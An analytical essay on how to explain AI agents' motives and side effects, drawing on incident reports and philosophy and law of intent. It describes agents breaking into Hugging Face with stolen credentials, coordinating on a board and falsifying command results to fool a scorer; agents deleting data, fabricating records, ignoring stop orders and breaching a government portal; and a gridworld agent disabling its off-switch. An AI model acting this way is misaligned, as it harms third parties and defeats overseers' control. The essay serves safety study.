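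**Messages from other agents.** One agent found the login details and hundreds used them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Without the board, the same purpose might have led to only a few separate attempts. OpenAI describes one such attempt from 13 May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, searched Hugging Face's website and used somebody's exposed login token to look for it. An agent could therefore turn to Hugging Face without encouragement from the board, but the board is needed to explain how 700 did so together.

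**Training to collaborate.** Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. An agent that cared only about its own score would leave such risks to others, but the investigators noticed no such free-riding. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed roughly level. An OpenAI researcher mentioned the collaboration training to Wijk and colleagues, but it was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

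If training didn't make the agents cooperative, they may have cooperated because a general way of fooling the scorer would help them all. In that case, they should have stopped helping whenever they expected to lose more than they gained. Two of the agents that considered risky experiments did weigh what they could lose. One still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It was already "poisoned", so it thought it had little to lose. Another had come up with this type of experiment, but it called off its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the others. These two agents treated helping others as a reason to act, but not as one that overrode everything else. They are only two cases, though, and the investigators also found an agent that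 reasoned, "We should obey collective."

The story also helps to explain why the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues think it faded partly because Hugging Face had nothing useful to the agents, so they gave up. But the investigators also found that a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, with no sign that they had expected to run out of budget together. They think some outside process probably shut these agents down, which the agents' purposes can't explain.

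### What the agents wrote about acting out of scope

Mythos 5 kept arguing that the person it was attacking was simulated, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that their actions were out of bounds. The investigators had an AI model scan between 10 and 30 transcripts for such reasoning, and it found many examples. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

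This agent gave two reasons for continuing, but it may not have acted on either. To find out whether the reasons mattered, investigators would have to rerun the agent with a solvable exercise, and then with no sign that others were attacking.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised that another's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided not to take part. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks" (in the investigators' paraphrase), but it went on using stolen login details. A third considered sending a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent accepted the veto. The email would have served much the same purpose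 as the break-in, so the purpose doesn't explain why the agents ruled out the email and carried on with the break-in.

None of the agents told a human what was happening. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. According to the AI model that analysed these cases, some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, although they didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

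### How the investigators established the motives

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, far more than they could read. They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators checked samples, but write that they had to rely heavily on the agents' findings.

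The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in motives. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had *overstated* the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board.

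An analyst with this tendency is likely to treat an agent's stated reason as its actual reason. This is more likely to hide an unstated motive, or make the agents' conduct look better than it was, than to favour the scorer over the answers, since most of the agents mentioned both. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

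The agents had also deliberately falsified the results of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden falsifications. Their first search for deception missed all the ones they later found. However, the agents had falsified what they appeared to do, and a separate scan found no sign that they were planning to manipulate their chains of thought, where they seemed to assume the scorer would not look. This makes their chains of thought better evidence about their motives than text written to persuade a reader, although an agent can still be wrong about why it acts.

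Missing records are less of a concern. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased many others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

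The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody reran the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not test whether it would still attack if told how OpenAI really scored the exercises. The claims about what would have happened without the false belief, or without the board, are therefore inferences from the records. OpenAI could try such experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not hold for the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents.

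### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives a different purpose. According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and tried to find or steal them from Hugging Face. What they took gives this some support, since it included private files from CyberGym, a similar set of exercises that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But an agent could want those files for the solutions or for clues about scoring, so the downloads don't show which it was after.

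OpenAI also reports that the agents tried to deceive the scorer, so the two accounts differ mainly on what led the agents to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues explain this better, since agents that only wanted the correct flags already had a way to compute them. OpenAI could reply that a flag isn't a full solution. An agent that expected the scorer to check its method might want a worked example that used the intended flaw. If so, it wanted the solution in order to satisfy the scorer, and the two accounts are more similar than they seem. But this can't be the whole explanation for agents with impossible exercises, because no such worked example exists for those exercises.

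The difference affects what might prevent another attack. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping solutions out of their reach would help. If they were trying to get past a scorer they had partly imagined, developers could also tell agents how they will be graded and let them report that an exercise is impossible. According to an opinion article in Mint, OpenAI now wants agents to stop or ask when a task is impossible, and wants scoring to account for how an agent completed a task.

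Much of OpenAI's report instead addresses why its models were disposed to behave like this. During training, models had received rewards for exploring and exploiting their surroundings when the intended tools did not work. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. The rewards plausibly caused the increase, but comparing the model with one trained without them would be a stronger test.

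In the evaluations, the agents had only brief, generic background instructions. In later experiments, OpenAI used the instructions and software that accompany its commercial coding agent, and the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. These results are preliminary, and they don't show whether the instructions or the software made the difference, because OpenAI changed both together. But they suggest that the same purpose might not have led to an attack in a different setting.

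### Whether talk of motives misleads

The incident led some people to speak of an "AI civilization" and revived the argument over whether we anthropomorphise these systems. The article in Mint describes the agents' persistence as "a design feature that looks like human will" and attributes it to training that rewarded success more clearly than stopping. On this view, the explanation lies in what the developers rewarded.

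Those rewards may well explain why the agents kept trying to pass impossible exercises. But they don't explain the central fact of the incident, which is that agents able to compute their flags spent days investigating the scorer. A model that had simply learned to cheat for rewards could have submitted the flag. To explain why these agents didn't, we need to mention what they believed about the scorer and what they were trying to do about it. We can do this without deciding whether their beliefs were much like ours.

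Wijk and colleagues sometimes use language that goes further than this. They write that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the board, citing messages such as "OH MY GOD!" A language model can produce those words without feeling anything, and the explanation of the attack would be the same whether or not it felt excitement. The paper also calls some agents altruistic. The word helps to explain the behaviour, since an altruistic agent should share discoveries that bring it no benefit, and many agents did. But it could give the wrong impression of an agent that ended its run only after concluding that its own chances were nearly gone.

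Saying that "the agents" wanted to understand the scorer can also be misleading, because the AI model labeled about 40% of the agents in the sample as having some other primary motive. We have to look at a particular agent's own transcript to learn why it joined the attack. To learn why so many joined on the same day, we have to look at what was on the board that morning, which doesn't require settling whether a group of agents can have an intention of its own.

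## Telling intended effects from side effects

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get into its servers. They must also have created days of repair work for the company's engineers, though presumably they weren't trying to. Nobody had asked for either effect, but only the first belongs in an account of the agents' intentions.

### Four ways to cause what nobody asked for

An agent can cause an effect outside its stated objective in at least four ways. The cloud agent could have destroyed the test data in any of these ways.

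| Class | The cloud agent's version | What explains the loss | What should change the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen accident | It had recorded the disks as empty | What it missed, and why | Telling it about the data |
| Foreseen by-product | It knew about the data and wanted the saving anyway | The saving, and how little the data counted against it | Making the loss count for more, or forbidding it |
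| Unauthorised means | It wiped the data because storing the data cost money | The loss itself, as a step towards the saving | Another route to the same saving, or a ban on this one |
| Different objective, learned in training | It had learned to clear out unused files, and would have done so for no saving | The learned objective | Retraining, since new instructions may not reach it |

In the first two rows, the loss is a side effect because the agent aimed at it neither as an end nor as a means. In the last two, the agent intended the loss. But the fourth class can overlap with the others, because an effect may be only a by-product of the learned objective. The CoinRun agent, for example, had learned to run to the end of the level, and it ran past the coin as a by-product.

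A firm that misclassifies the loss will probably choose the wrong remedy. For example, telling the agent about the data is useless if it already knew. The guarantee test identifies an agent that needed the loss, but it can't distinguish an accident from an accepted by-product, because the loss didn't help the agent in either case. To distinguish those, an investigator has to find out what the agent expected.

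"Unauthorised" is ambiguous too. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, distinguishes the task a person authorises, the individual operations the software permits, and the outcome. An agent may have permission for every command it runs even though nobody agreed to the result. In Huang's example, a user has approved 47 steps, but the approvals don't show what the steps will lead to. Here, a means is unauthorised if the people in charge didn't agree to it, even if the software permitted it.

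The classes apply to effects, not to whole incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has an "Intent" field that records whether a harm is presented as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. In one entry, a contractor in New South Wales uploaded the details of about 3,000 flood victims to ChatGPT, and the field is marked "Unintentional". The contractor presumably meant to upload the file but not to expose the victims' details. A field with these two values would also group an accepted by-product with an unauthorised means, since an agent expects both.

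### Bratman's two bombers

Michael Bratman's account of intention as a commitment gives investigators evidence to look for. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compares two bombers who both want to win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children, and he has decided that destroying the factory is worth their deaths. Both men expect the same deaths, but according to Bratman only Terror Bomber intends them.

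He argues that an intention plays three roles in a person's later thinking and action, and that the children's deaths play them only for Terror Bomber. First, a person has to work out how to achieve what he intends. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full and which bomb will kill them, while Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to hit the factory. Second, an intention rules out conflicting options. Suppose each man considers a troop movement that would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would wreck his plan, but Strategic Bomber can move the troops and still bomb the factory. Third, a person adjusts his actions to achieve what he intends. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber will change his target and Strategic Bomber won't.

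According to Bratman, people don't intend everything they take into account when deciding. One might object that Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths and chose a course of action that included them, so he seems to intend them too. Bratman agrees that he should weigh the deaths before he decides. But once Strategic Bomber has made up his mind, he does nothing to make sure that the children die.

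An execution trace can contain all three marks, so investigators may be able to find them without a rerun. They can see whether the cloud agent looks for another way to wipe the disk when one delete command fails, even if the disk costs nothing; whether it turns down a free backup; and whether it checks afterwards that the data is gone. If it does none of these things when it has the chance, it probably didn't intend the loss. But when a single command does everything, the agent has no further problem to solve, no conflicting option to reject and nothing to correct, so the trace looks the same whether it intended the loss or merely accepted it.

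### The closeness problem

Bratman's marks help only once we have said what the aim was, and an agent can describe its aim very narrowly. Terror Bomber might say that he only needs the enemy to *believe* the children are dead until the war ends, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they then came back to life. Philippa Foot gave a cruder example in 1967. Cavers with dynamite are trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. They might say that they intend only to blow him to pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, because blowing him to pieces is too close to killing him for the cavers to separate the two in that way. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying how close is too close the closeness problem, and without an answer to it, almost nothing harmful counts as intended.

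Huang writes that a coding tool at Amazon decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. The tool needed a fresh environment and had no use for an outage, but deleting an environment takes down everything running in it until it is rebuilt. If we asked a language model afterwards what it had intended, it could easily say that it meant only to replace the environment, so we have to base our description of its intention on something other than its answer.

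One reply is that an effect counts as intended if, in the circumstances, doing the intended thing consists in bringing about that effect. Blowing a man to pieces is a way of killing him. Deleting the only copy of some data is destroying it, though deleting one of two copies isn't. So on this reply the cloud agent did intend the loss, provided it knew that the disks held data and that there was no backup. Strategic Bomber still didn't intend the deaths, because destroying a factory doesn't consist in killing the children next door. However, the reply doesn't show that Terror Bomber intended the deaths, since looking dead and being dead are different things.

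A better answer in his case depends on how he has to plan. He wants the children to seem dead and cannot fake this, so he has to set about killing them. Their deaths are his means of making them seem dead, and all three of Bratman's marks apply. This is the most useful answer for someone reading a trace, because the agent's own planning shows which descriptions it had to work with. It fails for the cavers, who never have to plan the man's death because the explosion that clears the hole also kills him.

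Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 to ask whether the agent intended to involve the victims in something that served its purpose and that it knew would harm them, rather than whether it intended the harm itself. The cavers intend to do something to the man, and Terror Bomber intends to do something to the children, whereas Strategic Bomber has no use for the children. Extended to property, the idea also covers the cloud agent, which intended to do something to servers that the colleague was using and gained by doing so. That may be enough to blame someone for the loss. But Quinn's proposal changes only the moral test, and what the agent intended is still described just as narrowly.

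I think describing an agent's intention narrowly is mostly harmless when the aim is to explain its action. If the firm hears that the agent wanted the charges to stop and had no interest in the data, it learns what would have changed the agent's choice. The narrow description becomes a problem when someone offers it as an excuse.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur and investor Jason Lemkin was building a product with a coding agent made by Replit. Huang, relying on a report in Fortune, writes that Lemkin had set limits for the agent and put the important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up about 4,000 user records and wrongly told Lemkin that the deleted data could not be recovered. In screenshots that Lemkin posted at the time, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, panicked, and run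 a destructive command without asking.

Nobody has suggested what the agent could have gained from the records being gone, so the deletion was probably not a means to something else. The agent mentioned empty query results, which suggests an accident, because an agent that believes a database is empty expects to lose nothing by overwriting it. But it gave this explanation only afterwards, to an angry user. Bratman's marks of intention don't help here, because the deletion took a single command. The deletion was most likely an accident, but the evidence is weak.

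The agent also broke an instruction, and that effect may belong to a different class from the data loss. If the agent believed that the database was empty but knew that touching the database wasn't allowed, then it lost the data by accident but disobeyed knowingly.

According to Huang, the agent fabricated the user records "to cover the damage". This is a purpose-based explanation, and it needs evidence. The first thing to check is the order of events, because the agent can't have been covering up a deletion that hadn't happened yet. Programmers also fill empty tables with invented people to see whether a page works, and a coding agent might do the same without hiding anything. It matters a lot whether the agent labelled the records as samples or passed them off as real. The false statement about recovery doesn't fit well with a cover-up, because it made the damage look worse than it was,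 and an agent that wanted to hide a deletion would have had good reason to restore the data quietly.

### The email agent

Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting messages in bulk. She sent several commands to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she shut it down by hand. Huang reports that the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction.

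The agent surely intended to delete the emails, since deleting is one way of clearing an inbox. But it may not have known that it lacked her approval. If the instruction was no longer in its memory, it deleted the emails intentionally but went against her wishes by accident. Similarly, Chisholm's driver intentionally drove down the road but accidentally killed his uncle.

Forgetting the first instruction can't explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, because those commands were new. Perhaps the software held her messages back until the agent had finished its current batch, so the language model never read them and the whole episode was an accident of design. Or the model read them, knew that she objected, and went on deleting. In that case, either her objection counted for too little or the agent had some aim, such as finishing what it had started, that her orders didn't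 affect. Huang's account is compatible with all of these explanations. A log of when each command reached the model would show whether it received them while it was still deleting.

Companies often don't keep such records. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that they should log what inputs an agent received before each important action, when they arrived, and whether they influenced the decision or entered the agent's memory. Otherwise investigators can reconstruct what the agent did but not what influenced it. Inputs and their arrival times are easy to log, but a log entry alone can't establish that an input influenced a decision.

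### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures from the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

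In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. According to the statement, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent used its access to read technical information and source code, "all still with the objective" of finding the figure it was looking for.

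This is the clearest case of a means that nobody authorised. The agent needed the missing figure, and when the first agency's controls held, it looked for a way round them elsewhere. Politicians also described its conduct as deliberate. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and his deputy, Richard Marles, saying that it chose to "scale the fence". Both phrases imply that the agent understood it was being refused. If it treated the refusals as technical faults to work around, it still broke in to get the figure, but it didn't knowingly defy anyone.

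Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a parliamentary inquiry that agents can do unintended things when people use them "in an accidental way, which is what happened here". Kwon was talking about OpenAI's intentions and Albanese about the agent's, so the remark doesn't contradict what Albanese said. The agent meant to enter the portal, in whatever sense agents mean to do things, but OpenAI didn't mean to enter it.

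The evidence doesn't fully rule out that the agent was pursuing a different objective, learned in training. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in an email on 10 September that the agent had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. Writing a file doesn't in itself help to find a figure for skin medicines, though the agent may have been checking what its access allowed as a step towards finding one. But OpenAI had rewarded earlier models for exploiting their surroundings, as its report on Hugging Face describes, and an agent with that history might explore a server whether or not it needed to. In the same email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but by 28 September it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Either explanation could account for taking them, so it would help to know whether the agent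 tried to use them, and for what.

We could learn more from the order of the agent's steps. If it stopped exploring as soon as it had the figure, it probably wanted only the figure. If it kept opening files, it wanted something else as well. OpenAI could also rerun the task with the figure on a public page and see whether the agent still tried to break in. Until someone reports such a test, "all still with the objective" is OpenAI's interpretation of its own model, and is less alarming than the alternative.

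Whether an agent used unauthorised means can depend on rules that have nothing to do with the agent. In the Victorian health department's system, another of the Australian sites, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how far that information was meant to be accessible, because this depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system. Knowing the agents' aims would therefore not settle whether their means were unauthorised. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the data that agents downloaded appears to have been public, and Marles had described their contact with sites other than the Medicare portal as "entirely normal". But OpenAI's list also includes failed attempts to get past the institute's access controls. Although a failed attempt leaves no effect to classify as intended or a side effect, it is good evidence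 of what the agent was trying to do.

### Legal categories of intent

Criminal courts sort effects in a similar way. A person has direct intent if he aimed to cause the result, either for its own sake or as a means. He has oblique intent if he did not aim at the result but foresaw it as virtually certain. The usual example is a man who blows up a plane in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the crew will die. In 1998 the House of Lords held in *Woollin* that a jury may find that a defendant intended such a result. Someone is reckless if he knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and negligent if he fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The American Model Penal Code makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms "purposely", "knowingly", "recklessly" and "negligently".

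These legal categories do not match the four classes one to one. They divide foreseen by-products by how likely the agent thought they were. If the cloud agent was almost certain that deleting the servers would destroy data that somebody needed, this corresponds to oblique intent. If it put the chance at one in five and went ahead without checking, it was reckless. An accident is negligent only if the agent should have foreseen it. A learned objective has no category of its own, because courts seldom care where an aim came from.

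Oblique intent also makes the closeness problem matter much less in practice. However narrowly the cavers describe their aim, they obliquely intend the man's death, because they know that the dynamite will kill him. But Strategic Bomber is just as sure of the deaths he will cause, so he obliquely intends them too. Treating him like the cavers may be right for deciding guilt, but we can no longer tell from this category what he was trying to do.

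Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* proposes versions of these categories for machines. It defines direct and oblique intent, intent towards a means, and "ulterior" intent, which is doing one thing with a further aim. Ashton wants these definitions because some offences depend on why someone acted. Placing an order on an exchange is legal, but in the United States placing it with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept is a crime called spoofing. A trading algorithm might learn to spoof because it is profitable. Ashton argues that without a definition of intent that applies to the algorithm, its owner can't instruct it not to spoof and nobody can show that it did.

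The available tests match some legal categories better than others. The guarantee test checks for something like direct intent. The intention quotient that Cano Córdoba uses can score by-products as highly as aims, so it is closer to a test for oblique intent, though it doesn't measure foresight. Recklessness is harder to test for because it depends on whether the agent was aware of a risk, and the experiments on Mythos 5 show how difficult it is to establish what a model believes while it acts.

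### Responsibility without the agent's state

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense, so courts should judge what the programs do by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them liable. Chiappetta and Mahari agree that liability has to fall on human beings, but they see a gap where the law requires a guilty state of mind. If the developers had no such state of mind and the users were too far from the decision, nobody is held responsible, because the system itself can't owe legal duties.

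Something like this happened in Australia, where computer intrusion is illegal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal* reports that the government asked a taskforce whether anyone had committed an offence. A digest of press coverage, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, says that the agent got into the portal without breaking any current law. One reason may be the wording of the federal offence, which a person commits by causing unauthorised access to restricted data, intending to cause the access and knowing that it is unauthorised. No reports suggest that anyone at OpenAI met those conditions. The agent may have met them, but it is not a person, as the offence requires.

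The Australian government has since accepted the recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to consider making it a crime for companies to fail to prevent harm. Prosecutors presumably would not have to show what the agent intended. HeadTopics also reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the official announcement contains no deadlines or penalties and does not define when a model is out of control.

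On this approach, responsibility depends on the authority that people gave the agent. OpenAI gave a model without its full safeguards access to the live internet, so it should answer for the result whether the break-in was a means, a habit or a mistake. Huang similarly argues that after an incident we should ask what level of action a person had authorised and whether the harm occurred at that level. If nobody can specify the expected outcome of an instruction, the person giving it has granted "a license" rather than defined a task. By that standard, Lemkin granted a licence, although he wrote some conditions in capital letters, while Yue set a task with a clear limit that the software then lost.

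Assigning responsibility according to authority stops a company from escaping it by describing its agent's aim narrowly, but this works less well when several parties share the authority. Lemkin used an agent that Replit had built around a language model and hosted, and each party could have prevented the deletion in a different way. If the agent overwrote the database because it had misread an empty result, Replit could have kept it away from live data. If it had learned in training to finish the job whatever the user said, the model's developer had the best chance to correct that. If it lost an instruction, as Yue's agent reportedly did, whoever designed its memory should be held responsible. So a court that isn't concerned with the agent's guilt may still need to know why it acted, in order to decide which party failed to take reasonable care.

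## Counting effects that the objective leaves out

Somebody has to notice that the test data is gone before anyone can ask whether the cloud agent meant to destroy it. The agent's objective was to lower the bill, and the bill fell by $9,000, so a program that checks only the bill would mark the run as a success. Researchers have looked for general ways to count the effects that an objective leaves out, at first to make agents avoid them and more recently to find out how often agents cause them.

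### What the objective doesn't mention

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

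The robot can break a vase even if nothing in its objective favors breaking it. An objective that counts only one thing gives the same score to all outcomes equal in that respect, however much they differ in others. If the cloud agent counts only the saving, it will prefer a plan that saves $6,001 and destroys the data to one that saves $6,000 and destroys nothing. Amodei and colleagues also expect such effects to be harmful on average. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change nobody chose is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

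An agent's model of its surroundings leaves things out too. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that this is inevitable in complex settings. So even an agent whose objective gave full weight to the colleague's data could delete it by accident.

### Charging the agent for change

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, so that the designer doesn't have to list every vase. This requires a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a way to measure how far the actual state differs from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at step $t$ as

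$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the reward for the task. $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, $s'_{t+1}$ is its baseline, and $d$ is the difference between them. $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will walk round a vase to avoid breaking it, but will still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

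A simple choice for $d$ is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. However, an agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so it already pays the maximum and can break ninety-nine more for free. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how much the agent has put out of reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is

$$d(c; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(b, z) - R(c, z)\big), \qquad R(x, z) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{k}\big].$$

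Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all $N$ possible states $z$. $R(x, z)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $z$. The exponent $k$ is the number of steps this takes under policy $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and the maximum picks the best policy. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. Distant states count as harder to reach if it is below 1, while at exactly 1, $R$ depends only on whether the agent can reach the state at all. Because of the outer maximum with 0, the agent is penalized for making states harder to reach but gets no credit for making others easier to reach.

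Suppose the servers can be full-sized, small or gone, and the data can be intact or lost, which gives six states. At first the agent can reach all six, since it could copy the data elsewhere before giving up the servers. After plan A, it can rent new servers but can't restore the data, so it can't reach the three states with intact data. With $\gamma_r = 1$, plan A's relative reachability penalty is $3/6 = 0.5$. Plan B's is 0, because the agent can enlarge the servers again.

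Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count changes in what the agent could achieve instead. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and the agent pays whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

$$\Delta_i = \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|, \qquad \text{total reward} = r(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n}{K}.$$

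The penalty is the sum of $\Delta_i$ over the $n$ auxiliary goals, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in how well the agent could pursue goal $i$. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect from goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for slightly less. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The scale $K$ is usually the sum of all the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. Dividing by $K$ stops the result from depending on the units in which the designer scored the goals.

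The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer really cares about. Turner and colleagues reason that the ability to achieve one goal often goes with the ability to achieve others. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, probably including the one the designers would have written down if they had thought more carefully.

### The cloud bill with two more goals

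Suppose the firm gives its agent two auxiliary goals, "rerun the colleague's tests" and "keep the website up". Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Plan A makes it impossible to rerun the tests, while plan B slightly reduces the website's capacity. The table leaves out the division by scale.

| | Saving ($ thousands) | Rerun the tests | Keep the website up | Penalty | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 0.2 |
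|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Plan B | 6 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The agent takes plan B with a weight of 0.5 and plan A with a weight of 0.2. The choice flips at $\lambda = 1/3$, where $9 - 10\lambda = 6 - \lambda$. In the full formula the scale is $10 + 10 = 20$, so the weights 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to 10 and 4.

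The calculation doesn't show that one third is the right weight to give a colleague's data. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing useful, and lowering it until the agent starts to work. The weight needed to protect the data also depends on which plans the agent considers. If it could copy the data to cheap storage for $500 a month and then delete the servers, it would save 8.5 with no penalty. That beats plan A at any weight above 0.05, so even a small weight would have protected the data if the agent had considered a backup.

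### Trials on small boards

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On one board, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the way to the goal. To take the shortest route, the agent must push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route lets the agent push it somewhere it can still be moved back from. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with no penalty took the short route. Agents penalized only for being unable to return to the baseline did too, since either push prevents an exact return. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route.

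Turner and colleagues used five boards. On each, the agent should reach its goal without some particular side effect, which nobody describes to it.

| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch working | Saves a vase and leaves it safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
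| Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, charging only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The full version succeeded on every board, but it planned with a perfect model of the board. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their other design choices, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about which measure is better.

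In their trials, Krakovna and colleagues also used information that no real designer has. For each penalty, they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which reflected what the designer wanted. A designer who could write down such a score could give it to the agent as the objective.

### Choosing what to compare with

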